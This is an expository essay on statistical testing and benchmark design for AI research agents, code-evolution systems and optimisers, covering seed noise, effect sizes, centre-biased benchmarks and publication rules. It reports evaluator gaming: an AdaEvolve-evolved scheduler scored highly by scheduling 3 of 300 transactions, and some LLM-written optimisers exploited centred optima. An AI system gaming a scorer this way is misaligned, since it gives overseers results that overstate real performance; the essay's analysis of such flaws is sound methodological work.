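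Fixed seeds also don't stop an agent from submitting many recipes. If 100 recipes each have a true mean of exactly 3.28 and an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one passes. At p < 0.01, ten such recipes are enough to reach the same chance. If the same eight seeds are used every time, an agent may also find a recipe that happens to do well on them. Checking the final winner on eight new seeds would take little compute.

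Such mistakes do limited damage in the speedrun because every recipe has to reach the same target loss of 3.28. A lucky run may set a record that is a few steps too short, but it doesn't change the target for the next entrant. In a loop that keeps every edit that beats the last score, a lucky score becomes the standard for the next edit.

Outsiders usually don't know how many attempts came before a success. METR points out that the speedrun's history shows only the ideas that worked. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a human, and the public doesn't know how many failures preceded them or how much computation they used. OpenAI may disqualify entrants in its Parameter Golf contest if it discovers that they tried many seeds and submitted the lucky ones.

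The noise figure in the instructions was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 August runs the agent measured the noise instead of relying on that figure. These runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the loss slightly, because GPU calculations are not exactly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than that between seeds, so comparing recipes on a shared seed still works well.

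A recipe that passes the test supports a claim about that recipe. Claims about which AI model does better research need repeated runs of the whole agent. Eight training seeds inside one agent's run give only one observation of the agent, and an analyst who counted them as eight would be too confident, for the same reason as one who counts repeated runs on a test function as separate problems. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one.

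After 24 hours, the best runs of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 had reached 3,010 and 3,045 steps. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps at that point, so the 35-step gap is little evidence of which model is better. The best GPT-5.5 run stood at 3,234, a much more convincing difference. Fable 5 eventually reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, while Opus 5 reached its best result of 2,920 after 2.9 days. The experiment is good evidence that models fall into broad tiers, but weak evidence for how to rank models with similar results.

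### How large the difference is

Since enough runs can make even a worthless difference significant, an experimenter can test whether the gain exceeds some minimum instead of zero. Parameter Golf requires entrants to show at p < 0.01 that they have beaten the record by at least 0.005 nats (0.0072 bits per byte). (Like the speedrun, it exempts changes that only make the computer faster.)

One submission from April 2026, *SP8192 + GPTQ Embeddings + Depth Recurrence + MuonEq-R + SDClip* (2026), reports an average of 1.0856 bits per byte over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0007. The minimum gain required for a new record is ten times that standard deviation. A t-test with five runs adds only 0.0012 to the required margin, so the submission would qualify if the previous record were about 1.094 or worse. The minimum gain makes up most of that margin, and luck is a minor concern. The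 rule's drawback is that small real improvements don't count until someone combines enough of them to reach the minimum.

Most papers don't have an official minimum, so the simplest remedy is to report the size of the difference with a confidence interval. At 1,410 steps, the students' correction lowered the loss by 0.0045, with a 95% interval from 0.0036 to 0.0054. For the new version against the previous record, the interval runs from a loss 0.0020 lower to one 0.0004 higher. This second interval shows that any improvement is small and that the new version could be slightly worse, which readers can't learn from "not significant" alone.

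An effect size puts the difference on a scale that doesn't depend on the units. For the signed-rank test, Jeong and colleagues report the sum of the ranks in favour of the search minus the sum against it, divided by the total. On Chesseract this is (52 − 3)/55 = 0.89. A value of 1 would mean the search helped on every seed, whether by ten points or a hundredth of a point, so readers still need the average gain, which was two points.

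In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend reporting, among other measures, the probability of improvement. This is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other on a randomly chosen task, with 50% meaning neither has an advantage. On a single task it equals the share of winning pairs in the rank-sum test, which was 86% for method A in the earlier example. They calculate an interval for it by repeatedly resampling the recorded runs for each task. If results follow bell curves, the students' new version has about a 66% chance of a lower loss than the previous record in a single run of each. For the correction, with the same number of steps, the chance is over 99%. The measure is easy to understand, but like the rank-sum test it ignores the size of failures.

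Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017) go further in *Time for a Change* and argue for replacing significance tests with Bayesian analysis. One of them, Demšar, had recommended the signed-rank and Friedman tests eleven years earlier. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible different gains were before the experiment, and updates it with the results. It can then give the probability that one method is better, which is what people often want from a p-value. They also define a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, and suggest one percentage point either way for classifier accuracy. The result is three probabilities: that the first method is better, that the second is better, and that the two are practically equal.

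For the speedrun example with an average of 3.2785, a standard prior that favours no particular value gives a 96% probability after five runs that the true mean is below 3.28, and over 99% after ten. These probabilities are one minus the p-values, so the Bayesian method adds little to a test against a fixed target. It helps more with comparing the students' two versions. If a difference of less than 0.0005, or about four training steps, doesn't matter, the new version has roughly a 67% chance of a lower loss than the previous record, a 31% chance of being practically equal and a 2% chance of being worse.

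These figures depend on the prior. If most changes to a program fail, a prior that treats large gains and tiny ones as equally plausible is too optimistic, and a more sceptical one would lower the 67%. The figures also depend on the region of equivalence. If differences of up to 0.001 count as equivalent, the chance that the new version is better falls to about 34%, and the chance that the two are practically equal rises to 66%. An experimenter who sets the region after seeing the results can therefore use it to get the conclusion they want.

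## Benchmark problems that leak, change or wear out

The rules so far concern how to measure performance on problems already chosen. If the problems are unsuitable, more runs only make a misleading answer more precise. Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, gives an example. The Runge Kutta Optimizer, a metaheuristic from 2021, ran 20 times on the 30-variable Rastrigin function, a standard test with many valleys. It found the lowest point almost exactly, with an average error of no more than 0.00000001. LSHADE, a strong older method, had an average error of 10.8.

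Kůdela then moved the function sideways by a tenth of the search range and repeated the runs. LSHADE's error hardly changed, at 11.0, but the Runge Kutta Optimizer's error rose to 29.9, which made it the worse of the two. The original function has its lowest point in the middle of the search area, and this optimiser tends to move towards the middle, so more runs on the original function would not have revealed the problem.

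### Shifting and rotating the problems

The developers of COCO designed its main suite of test functions, BBOB, to prevent such shortcuts. BBOB has 24 functions, and each comes in many instances. If f is a function with its lowest point at zero, an instance has, in simplified form, the formula

g(x) = f(R(x − s)),

where s moves the lowest point to a new place and R rotates the function around it. With a random s, an algorithm gains nothing by looking at zero first. Rotation removes a different shortcut. On some functions, the best value of each variable doesn't depend on the others. With ten variables and 100 values to try for each, a program can then work through them one variable at a time and finish after 1,000 evaluations. After a rotation, the best value of one variable usually depends on the rest, so this no longer works.

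Hansen and colleagues treat different instances of a function as repetitions of the same experiment. They consider the position of the lowest point irrelevant, and averaging over instances removes its influence. The formulas are public, so people can work out why an algorithm does well on a function, but the algorithm receives only scores.

The protection isn't complete. Xu, Zhong and Yu (2026) note in *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* that BBOB places the lowest points of four functions by different rules from the rest. On two of these functions, an optimiser written by a language model did well by sampling near the centre, and the optimiser's developers left those cases out of their results. Xu and colleagues think researchers should report such cases instead. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which regularities are common in real problems, so a suite without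 regularities may also be unrealistic.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Hans-Paul Schwefel, a pioneer of the field, wrote in a 1975 doctoral thesis that there seemed to be no clear answer to the question of the best search strategy, as *Benchmarking in Optimization* recalls. The no-free-lunch theorem made part of this exact. Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state it for a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. The algorithms never score the same candidate twice, and they know nothing about the problem except the scores they have seen. Let s(f, m, a) be the first m scores that algorithm a sees on problem f. Then for any two algorithms a and b, any performance measure c and any value k,

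number of problems with c(s(f, m, a)) = k  =  number of problems with c(s(f, m, b)) = k,

counting every possible way of assigning scores to candidates as one problem. The two algorithms therefore have the same average result, and also the same number of good and bad results.

Suppose, for example, that one of four candidates is good, the other three are bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. An algorithm is equally likely to find the good one on its first, second, third or fourth attempt, whatever order it tries them in, so it needs 2.5 evaluations on average. A bad score gives it no information about which of the remaining candidates is good.

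This rules out the claim that an algorithm is the best on average over all possible problems, but one algorithm can still be better than another on a smaller class. All algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely problems only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that scrambling any problem's scores among its candidates always gives another problem in the set. Realistic sets rarely meet this condition. If neighbouring candidates always have fairly similar scores, for example, some scramblings would put the best score next to the worst and produce a problem outside the set. Architecture search probably doesn't meet the condition either, since a small change to a network usually changes its accuracy only a little.

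Igel and Toussaint also show that very few sets are closed. With four candidates and two possible scores, their formula gives 31 closed sets out of 65,535. In *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019), McDermott finds this argument unconvincing because nobody chooses real problems by drawing a set at random. The argument about neighbouring candidates doesn't have this weakness. McDermott concludes that general-purpose metaheuristics may already suit the structure of real problems, and that researchers can often ignore the theorem. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) reports that no such theorem holds for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

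All this shows only that one algorithm *can* be better than another on the problems people care about. Finding out which is better still takes experiments, and their results apply only to problems similar to those in the benchmark.

### Optimisers that look in the middle

Many researchers in evolutionary computation ignored the lesson of BBOB and kept using older functions whose lowest point is in the middle. Kůdela (2022), in *A critical problem in benchmarking and analysis of evolutionary computation methods*, examined seven recent methods from respected journals, all with a bias towards the centre. On shifted functions and more advanced benchmarks, only one consistently beat two of the oldest methods in the field. Three did about as well as those two, two did very badly, and one barely beat random search.

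In the 2023 study, Kůdela ran 90 methods on 13 functions before and after the shift. For each method, Kůdela divided the error after the shift by the error before it and took the geometric mean of the 13 ratios. A mean above 10 counted as centre bias. By this rule, 47 of the 90 methods were biased. None of the 47 dated from before 2012, but 34 of the 39 methods published from 2019 to 2022 had the bias. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and three methods exceeded it only slightly, with means between 10.9 and 12.8. But 37 of the 47 had means above 1,000.

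Xu and colleagues applied a version of this test to 330 metaheuristics designed by people and 329 optimisers written by language models. With five variables, 46% of the human designs and 2% of the machine-written ones had the bias. These figures exclude some that they had to test differently or that failed to finish. The two collections aren't directly comparable, because the human designs came from software libraries, whereas most of the machine-written programs had been selected as the best in a search on a suite with few central optima, where searching the centre would seldom have helped.

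To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues used LLaMEA, a code-evolution system that designs optimisers. They ran it 20 times with centred training functions and 20 times with functions that moved to a new random position for every run. When they tested the final programs on ten variables, 5 of the 20 programs from centred training were biased, compared with none of the 20 from shifted training. That difference isn't significant after correction for two tests (p = 0.094), but the history of the searches also supports the explanation. A biased program took the lead in six searches with centred functions and survived to the end in five of them. With shifted functions, a biased program took the lead in three searches, and an unbiased one replaced it within a few generations in all three.

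One of the five survivors owed its success to a bug. The program created some members of its population as rows of zeros and never filled them in, which put them exactly at the centre of the search space. On new runs with centred functions, it scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards fast progress. Fixing the bug lowered this to 0.44. On shifted functions, the program scored 0.43 with the bug and about 0.44 without it, so the bug helped only on centred functions.

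Code that refers to the centre isn't always a cheat, though. Another survivor, a version of CMA-ES, started at the centre of the search area, which is a sensible first guess if the optimum could be anywhere. When Xu and colleagues gave it a random starting point instead, its score on shifted functions fell from 0.50 to 0.23. They therefore suggest asking whether the code still helps when the optimum moves.

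### New names for old methods

Many of these methods belong to a larger group that takes its names and vocabulary from animals, physics or society. In *Metaheuristics*, Sörensen (2013) complained of a "tsunami" of such methods, whose inventors invariably promised better results than earlier ones. Sörensen objected that many of the papers described familiar procedures in new terms, but did not object to every metaphor. Simulated annealing, an earlier method, borrows the idea of slowly cooling metal, and it introduced a useful new rule, to accept some changes that make a solution worse, but less often as the "temperature" falls.

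Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo (2026) report in *Beyond metaphors* that over 500 metaphor-based algorithms have been published. In the grey wolf optimiser, the "alpha", "beta" and "delta" wolves are the best solutions, and the others move towards them much as in particle swarm optimisation. Cuckoo search is essentially a variant of evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, with a component from another known method. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues say that papers of this kind typically compare the new method with outdated or poorly tuned ones on easy benchmarks. More than 90 researchers signed an open letter asking journal editors to stop publishing such papers, but the number of new algorithms kept growing. Molina, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) still list inadequate benchmarking and algorithms whose only novelty is their metaphor among the field's main problems.

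A lack of new ideas and a bias towards the centre are separate faults. The bat, firefly and moth-flame algorithms all passed Kůdela's test, although Camacho-Villalón and colleagues count them among the rebranded methods. The Runge Kutta Optimizer failed it badly. Its inventors had criticised "fancy" metaphors and promised a mathematical foundation instead, so reviewers who looked only for animal names would have missed its bias.

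### Rankings that depend on the suite

Well-designed suites can also disagree about which method is best. Cenikj and colleagues got conflicting results from five suites, and they point out that an author could use BBOB or the 2017 suite from the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) competitions to argue for particle swarm optimisation, the CEC 2015 suite to argue for differential evolution, and the CEC 2013 or 2014 suite to argue that these two methods and CMA-ES are about equally good. Each claim would be supported by 30 runs per problem and a proper significance test.

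The choice of benchmark suite can substantially change the final ranking, according to the summary in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Transformation Using a Parameterized CEC 2017 Benchmark* (2026) of a study by Piotrowski, Napiorkowski and Piotrowska, *Choice of benchmark optimization problems does matter*. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) made new problems by adding and subtracting the functions of a small benchmark, and even this changed the rankings in a consistent way. Rankings also depend on the evaluation budget. CMA-ES and BFGS swap places on one BBOB function as the number of evaluations grows, so a suite that prescribes short runs favours methods that make fast early progress.

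Cenikj and colleagues suggest choosing problems for their variety. They calculated 63 features for each of 222 problems, such as how strongly the scores vary, then sorted the problems into 21 groups and took one from each. BBOB had problems in 19 of the groups, while each CEC suite covered between two and six. Most selections made this way led to the same conclusion, that only CMA-ES and particle swarm differed significantly. But with so few problems, the test could easily have missed other differences.

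### A scheduler that skips most of the work

Where a program scores the candidates, as in code evolution, the weak point may be the scoring program. One of the tasks in the experiments by Oved and colleagues is to put 100 database transactions in an order that lets them all finish as early as possible. The evaluator uses three such workloads and computes the score as 1,000,000/(1 + total time). It checks that a schedule is a valid ordering of the transactions it contains, but not that it contains all 100. The best programs from 40 searches with each strategy were:

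| Strategy | Score | Total time | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction from each workload and ignored the other 99. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 searches ended this way. Extra runs exposed the bad benchmark here, but only because the score was absurdly high. OpenEvolve's program left out about 45 transactions and scored just 13% more than EvoX's complete schedule, a gain that could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a better algorithm.

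The exploit also affects the averages. A single AdaEvolve search scored 4,766 on average, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both of the exploiting searches scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

Oved and colleagues explain the flaw but keep all the programs in their results because they wanted scores comparable with those in earlier papers, which used the same evaluator. Requiring every schedule to contain all 100 transactions would fix the flaw, but it would make the earlier scores unusable until someone checked the programs that produced them.

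### Tables of trained networks

Researchers have tried to make a stable benchmark suite for architecture search by doing all the training in advance. In NAS-Bench-201, every network is built from copies of one small block with six connections. Each connection uses one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible networks. NAS-Bench-201 trained all of them on three image datasets and published the results. A search method can look up a network's accuracy instead of training it, which makes hundreds of search runs practical, but anyone can also look up which network in the table is best.

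Such a table is possible only for a small set of networks, which also makes the benchmark easy. If 300 networks are chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one is in the top 1%, so sophisticated methods have little room to do better than random choice. The table also cannot score networks outside it, so it is of no use for systems such as AgentNAS or GraphIR, in which a language model can write a new network.

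The table also preserves the luck of the original training runs. It holds only a few runs per network, and a network that happened to train well keeps its high score in every search. If a thousand networks are about equally good, the highest stored score will be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations of the remaining noise. Repeating a search 500 times on the table doesn't correct this, because every search uses the same stored scores. Only new training runs would show that the lucky networks are ordinary.

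Finally, the results are public, so a language model that proposes networks may have seen the best ones in its training data. It could then find them quickly without searching well. A person can cause a similar problem by adjusting a search method until it does well on this table.

### When old and new scores no longer compare

Suppose a paper reports a new method's score on the current version of a benchmark and compares it with an old method's published score from an earlier version. If S(method, version) is the score and higher is better, the apparent gain is

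S(new, current) − S(old, earlier) = [S(new, current) − S(old, current)] + [S(old, current) − S(old, earlier)].

The first bracket is the improvement in the method, and the second is the effect of changing the benchmark. Separating them requires running the old method on the current version.

A contest's rules can cause such a change. In Prime Intellect's August experiment, the stricter test raised the speedrun baseline from 3,250 steps to 3,290, so Fable 5's best result was an improvement of 564 steps rather than the 524 that a comparison with the public leaderboard would have given. New hardware or faster software can also move the baseline, even if the method stays the same.

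A change in the data can have a much larger effect. Language models divide text into tokens, and researchers often report the loss per token. A model with a loss of 0.8 bits per byte has a loss of 3.2 bits per token if its tokens average four bytes, and 4.0 if they average five. A team that switched to longer tokens could think its model had become much worse when it was just as good. Autoresearch and Parameter Golf avoid this by measuring bits per byte, but replacing the validation text would still make their scores incomparable.

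After the evaluator is corrected, a claim about a particular scheduling program can be rechecked by running the saved program through it. A claim about a search strategy requires repeating the searches, because a program that skipped transactions would not have taken the lead and later proposals would have built on a different program. Forty searches with one strategy used an average of 194 million tokens, so repeating them for all three strategies would take nearly 600 million.

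### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen versions | New results compare with old ones | Known faults remain, and people adapt their methods to the benchmark |
| Rerun baselines | Old and new methods face the same conditions | Computing time, and the effort of tuning old methods properly |
| Hidden instances | Methods cannot rely on known answers | Someone has to create new problems and run other people's programs |
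| Periodic renewal | The benchmark stays difficult and relevant | Old scores lose their meaning |

Freezing a benchmark is the easiest remedy. More than a hundred algorithms have results on COCO's functions, and Hansen and colleagues want these results to remain comparable over decades, so an author can compare a new algorithm with all of them without rerunning any. Maintainers can still correct an error if they use version numbers to keep old and new scores separate. Somebody has to decide when a fault is serious enough to justify a new version, and the fault in the scheduling evaluator clearly was.

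Rerunning baselines is easy when a run takes seconds. In AI training it can take as much compute as testing the new method, and a rerun done with too little effort brings back the problem of the badly tuned baseline. Researchers can reduce the work by rerunning only the strongest competing methods, and by publishing their code and trained models so that others don't have to rebuild them.

Hidden instances of mathematical functions take almost no effort to make, because a program can draw a new shift for every run. For a language model, people usually have to write new questions or collect new text, and an organiser has to keep them secret. Hidden problems also become less useful if entrants see their score after every submission, because they can try many versions and keep the one that happens to suit those problems. New instances of the same kind also test only part of what people want to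 know. The independent test by Xu and colleagues used new positions for the same 12 functions, so it could reveal a bias towards the centre but not whether a method works only on those functions.

Periodic renewal deals with that by bringing in different problems, as the CEC competitions have done every year or two. Every method that people still want to compare then has to run on the new version. Running one familiar method on both versions and using the difference to convert the other methods' old scores works only if the change affects every method equally. When Kůdela shifted the Rastrigin function, LSHADE's error rose by 0.2 and the Runge Kutta Optimizer's by 29.9, so a conversion based on LSHADE would have left the Runge Kutta Optimizer in first place.

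## The case for and against making the rules binding on AI claims

Researchers can ignore a recommendation. A binding rule means that a journal, a contest or a research team turns down a claim that doesn't meet it. The argument for binding rules has four premises:

1. A claim that one method is better than another is a claim about a distribution of outcomes.
2. One run of each method cannot support such a claim when the gain is close to the noise floor.
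3. The rules of evolutionary computation can support it.
4. Researchers can afford to follow these rules, or can use cheaper substitutes.

If all four premises are true, reviewers have good reason to reject a method claim that rests on one lucky run. But each premise faces serious objections.

### Products that anyone can check

A method claim is almost by definition about a distribution of results. The dispute is over how many AI claims are method claims. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent chose four indexes, lookup structures that speed up queries, for a database. The indexes cut the work of answering the database's typical queries by 88.55%, and every query still returned the same answer. The owner of such a database can check both facts and has no reason to care how many other searches would have failed.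 A rule requiring 30 searches would only delay a useful result.

This objection is right, and a sensible rule would exempt artefact claims, provided the score comes from data the search did not use. But people often describe a product in words that also praise the process. For example, "Our agent discovered a better set of indexes" suggests that the agent would do as well if it were run again.

Ning and colleagues propose an audit that separates the two claims. The product must first beat a baseline by a preset margin on data that stay sealed until the agent has submitted it. Fresh agents with the same language model, budget and starting information then try to match the score without making any new measurements. If one succeeds, the original agent's experiments were not needed to reach that score. If none of n agents succeeds, the chance that another would succeed is at most

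1 − α^(1/n),

where α is the accepted risk that this limit is too low. With α = 0.01 and 96 failures, the limit is 4.7%. An optional third stage compares agents that receive true results from their experiments with agents that receive uninformative messages.

Two of the audits used real data, on yacht hulls and on radar signals. A data-analysis program had four on–off settings, and the agent had to estimate how well each of the 16 combinations worked. It received two results, could measure eight more, and had to predict the other six. It scored 0.768 on the yacht data and 0.655 on the radar data. None of the 96 fresh agents in either audit came within 0.05 of these scores, but they were at a disadvantage because they had only two of the ten measured results, and the evaluator copied measured results straight into the answer.

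When new agents in the repeat trials could make their own measurements, they came within 0.05 of the original score in 9 of 30 trials on the yacht data and 16 of 30 on the radar data. The original scores were genuine, but someone who ran the yacht agent once would probably not have come that close, since the 95% interval for its success rate is 15% to 49%.

The same audits show that a rule can be too strict. On the radar data, agents given true feedback succeeded 16 times, and agents given uninformative messages never did. If feedback made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about three times in 100,000. Yet the audit recorded the effect of feedback as inconclusive, because the protocol required a large minimum effect and a separate check on the uninformative messages, and the results met neither requirement.

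### When the effect is very large

Repeating an experiment many times seems pointless when the gain is very large. By the usual formula for the number of runs, one run of each method is enough if the gain exceeds four standard deviations.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, report gains of this size. Their system, which shares a name with Karpathy's Autoresearch, uses an AI agent to tune the training settings of a neural network that steers a simulated spacecraft. The system also trains a network with fixed default settings on ten seeds to measure how much results vary between seeds. After the search, it retrains the best candidates on ten new seeds. It accepts a candidate only if the candidate's average beats the default's by at least two of the default's standard deviations.

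| Task | Default settings | Accepted settings | Gain in standard deviations of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target (average miss in metres) | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 15.0 |
| Docking around a forbidden zone (penalty score) | 8.45 ± 1.55 | 0.38 ± 0.07 | 5.2 |

Because the noise was already known, one run of each would have been enough to establish either gain over the default settings. Choosing between the finalists was harder. In docking, the settings with the best single run had scored 0.33, but they averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Another candidate, with a wider network, averaged 0.38. The difference between these averages is almost three standard errors, so Jain and Linares were right to switch. If they had published the best single run, they would still have been right that their settings beat the default, but probably wrong about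 which settings were best.

If nobody has measured the noise, even a very large gap between two methods needs a few runs to confirm. With three runs of each method, a two-sided rank-sum test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, however far apart the results are. With four runs of each, the minimum is about 0.03. A t-test can reach significance with fewer runs, but it assumes that results follow a bell curve.

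A large average gain is also poor evidence about rare failures. All ten retrained docking networks stayed out of the forbidden zone, but ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. This uncertainty matters less for a real mission because the spacecraft would carry only one trained network. Engineers should test that network from many more starting positions than the 128 used here. More training seeds would show how reliable the training method is, which matters to people who will train their own networks.

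The agent ran only once on each task. In the first task, its best single run missed by 0.094 metres, compared with 0.635 metres for the best of 60 random settings. But the random search tried only settings with less training than the agent's winning settings used, and Jain and Linares call the comparison suggestive. They acknowledge that they have not measured how much the agent's searches vary.

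### Hooker's case against contests

In 1995 J. N. Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University objected to comparing algorithms by racing them. If he is right, careful rules only make a bad kind of experiment more precise.

Hooker (1995) argued in *Testing Heuristics* that a contest shows which algorithm is faster but not why. Each competing algorithm combines its inventor's best ideas, so nobody can tell which idea made the difference. Contests also reward programming skill and years of polishing. Hooker cites a suggestion that interior-point methods, now a standard way of solving linear programs, might have looked unpromising if they had appeared a few years later, after their older rivals had improved. Benchmarks add another bias, because researchers usually publish new test problems along with an algorithm that solves them, and later algorithms succeed if they suit those problems.

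Hooker wanted controlled experiments instead. In one example, he and a colleague studied programs that decide whether a set of logical formulas can all be true. Each program picks a variable, tries setting it to true and then to false, and repeats this with the next variable. Researchers had two explanations for why some rules for picking the variable worked better. Good rules might lead to subproblems that are more likely to have a solution, or they might simplify the subproblems as much as possible. Hooker and his colleague built a mathematical model of each explanation, derived predictions, and tested them with plain programs that differed only in this rule. The results refuted the first explanation and agreed with the second. The programs were slower than the best in the literature, so by the usual standards the study had contributed nothing.

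Much of this applies to AI training. Comparing two complete training programs doesn't show which part of the better one helped, and the record of evolutionary computation shows that 20 or 30 careful runs on a poor benchmark can support a false conclusion. The third premise therefore needs a qualification. The rules can support the claim that a method did better on certain problems under certain conditions, but they can't explain why it did better or show that the result applies elsewhere.

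Hooker's alternative still needs most of the rules, though. Hooker proposed generating a set of problems for every combination of relevant characteristics, averaging the results within each set and testing the differences statistically. When the procedure is random, testing the effect of changing one component still means comparing two distributions of results.

To explain their gains, Jain and Linares undid the agent's changes one at a time and retrained the network. In the first task, they classed a change as having no effect if undoing it altered the average miss by less than 0.13 metres, half the default's standard deviation. But the tuned network's average miss was only 0.101 metres, so undoing a change could double the error and still count as no effect. Four changes met this standard, but undoing all four together raised the average miss from 0.101 to 0.192 metres. Jain and Linares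 kept the four changes, although this rise was also below their threshold. The tuned network's standard deviation, 0.007 metres, would have been a better yardstick.

Hooker also accepted contests for development, where people need a fast finished product. An engineer choosing an optimiser for next week's training run can use a reliable ranking without an explanation. But Hooker's argument rules out requiring a new method to win. A good publication rule would accept a well-run experiment in which the new idea failed, as Hooker recommended.

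The same year, *Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic Methods* (Barr, Golden and colleagues, 1995) took a less radical approach, offering guidelines for well-planned tests and full disclosure. *Fair Comparison of Population-based Heuristic Approaches* (Csébfalvi and Csébfalvi, 2012) returned to Hooker's paper 17 years later and found the problem of fair comparison essentially unchanged. It objected to the continuing habit of reporting one result per problem.

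### The model that nobody can train thirty times

The most obvious objection is cost. A company may put most of its available computing power into one large training run. If reviewers insisted on 30 runs, they would never see evidence about the largest models, which many people care about most. Companies would keep their results private, or academic researchers would be unable to afford to publish while companies still could.

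A company that trained one large model can still publish its measured abilities, since that is an artefact claim. It can also report that it used a new method and got a good model. It needs a comparison only if it also claims that the method caused the improvement, and it can run that comparison on smaller models.

A team could train models at 1/64, 1/32, 1/16 and 1/8 of the full size, using ten seeds for each of two methods at each size. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, and all 80 runs together use about 41% as much compute as one full-size run. If the gain of one method over the other changes by a fixed amount each time the model doubles in size, and the standard deviation σ between runs is the same at every size, a straight line fitted to the four gains predicts the gain at full size with a standard error of 0.93σ. One full-size run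 of each method would give a standard error of 1.41σ and use almost five times as much compute as the 80 smaller runs.

The calculation depends on the straight line, which raises another objection, that results from many small runs may not hold for one large run. Muon's lead over AdamW shrank in larger models in one study but held steady in another that scaled the settings differently. More seeds would not have settled that disagreement. A pair of full-size runs could check the line, but because of noise it would reliably detect only a departure of more than about 3.3σ.

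*Signal and Noise* provides evidence on how often small models correctly predict which training data will do better at a larger size. The study used models trained on 25 collections of text and checked whether each pair of collections ranked in the same order at a small size as at 1 billion parameters. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that did. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Test | Decision accuracy with the usual score | With bits per byte |
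|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing sensible endings) | 74% | 95% |
| Minerva MATH | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46% | 77% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74% | 96% |
| Average of all 30 tests | 77% | 84% |

These figures are for small models with 150 million parameters. The usual score counts correct answers, and these models solve so few mathematics problems that ranking them by it is no better than guessing. Bits per byte measures how much probability a model assigns to the correct answer, so it shows differences between models long before they can produce that answer. Changing the measure therefore helped far more on these tests than extra seeds could have.

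Researchers can also predict a large model's score directly. *Signal and Noise* fitted curves to small models and predicted the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters. With bits per byte as the metric, the error was 0.3% on HellaSwag but 8.4% on ARC Challenge, a science test. Such a prediction can hardly confirm that a new method improves the ARC Challenge score by 2%, unless the errors for the old and new methods mostly cancel.

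Small models thus substitute well for large ones in testing some claims but not others. The rankings in *Signal and Noise* compare training data rather than optimisers or architectures, and they cover models only up to 1 billion parameters. A publication rule could require authors to show that their small-scale measure had predicted earlier results for larger models, and to limit their claim to the range they tested.

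### Other ways to save runs

Measuring the noise floor once and using it for later comparisons saves the most runs. If a team already knows σ, the standard deviation between runs, one run of each method can establish any lead above 2.8σ at the usual 5% level. But σ may differ between methods. In the first spacecraft task, the default settings had 37 times the standard deviation of the tuned ones. Using the larger figure for both is cautious when testing whether a gain exists, but it made the test of individual changes almost useless. Using a stable method's noise floor for an unstable new method would lead to lucky results being accepted as real gains.

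Estimating the noise from the last saved versions of one model takes even less compute. *Signal and Noise* checked this method by training 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Tests that fluctuated more within a run also varied more between runs, with R² values of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. The estimate is therefore a good guide to which tests are noisy, but it could still be, for example, half or twice the actual variation between runs. A team should compare the two on at least a few repeated runs before using the estimate in a significance test.

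Pairing helps when two methods can share part of a run. Gandhi and colleagues tested the extra training step in LESS by running each search with and without it from the same partly trained network. The version with the step chose a better network in 19 of 24 pairs, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. After the first 16 pairs showed an average gain of 0.53 points, they ran eight new pairs, which showed a gain of 0.67. All 24 searches with the extra step took under three hours on one graphics card, so computing time does not justify relying on a single run in research of this kind.

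A team can also stop early when the answer is clear. Repeated checks produce false alarms, but the team can avoid this by planning its checks beforehand and raising the threshold. For example, it can check the results after nine runs of each method and, if necessary, again after 18. At each check, it announces a difference only if the averages are at least 2.18 standard errors apart, instead of 1.96. If σ is known, the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%. With a true gain of 2σ, the experiment ends after nine runs of each method 98% of the time. With a gain of 1σ, it takes just under 14 runs of each on average, compared with the usual 16. With no gain, it nearly always runs to the end, so the method saves few runs when most ideas fail.

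Ning and colleagues tried a related rule on their data about repeated implementations of the same idea. The rule starts with one program for each of four ideas. If the best two scores are too close to separate from noise, it adds four programs for each of those two ideas, for a total of 12. Giving every idea five programs would take 20. In the simpler of their two regimes, even four programs led to choices about as good as those from 20. In the freer regime, using more programs improved the choices. Ning and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it covers only 18 small tasks.

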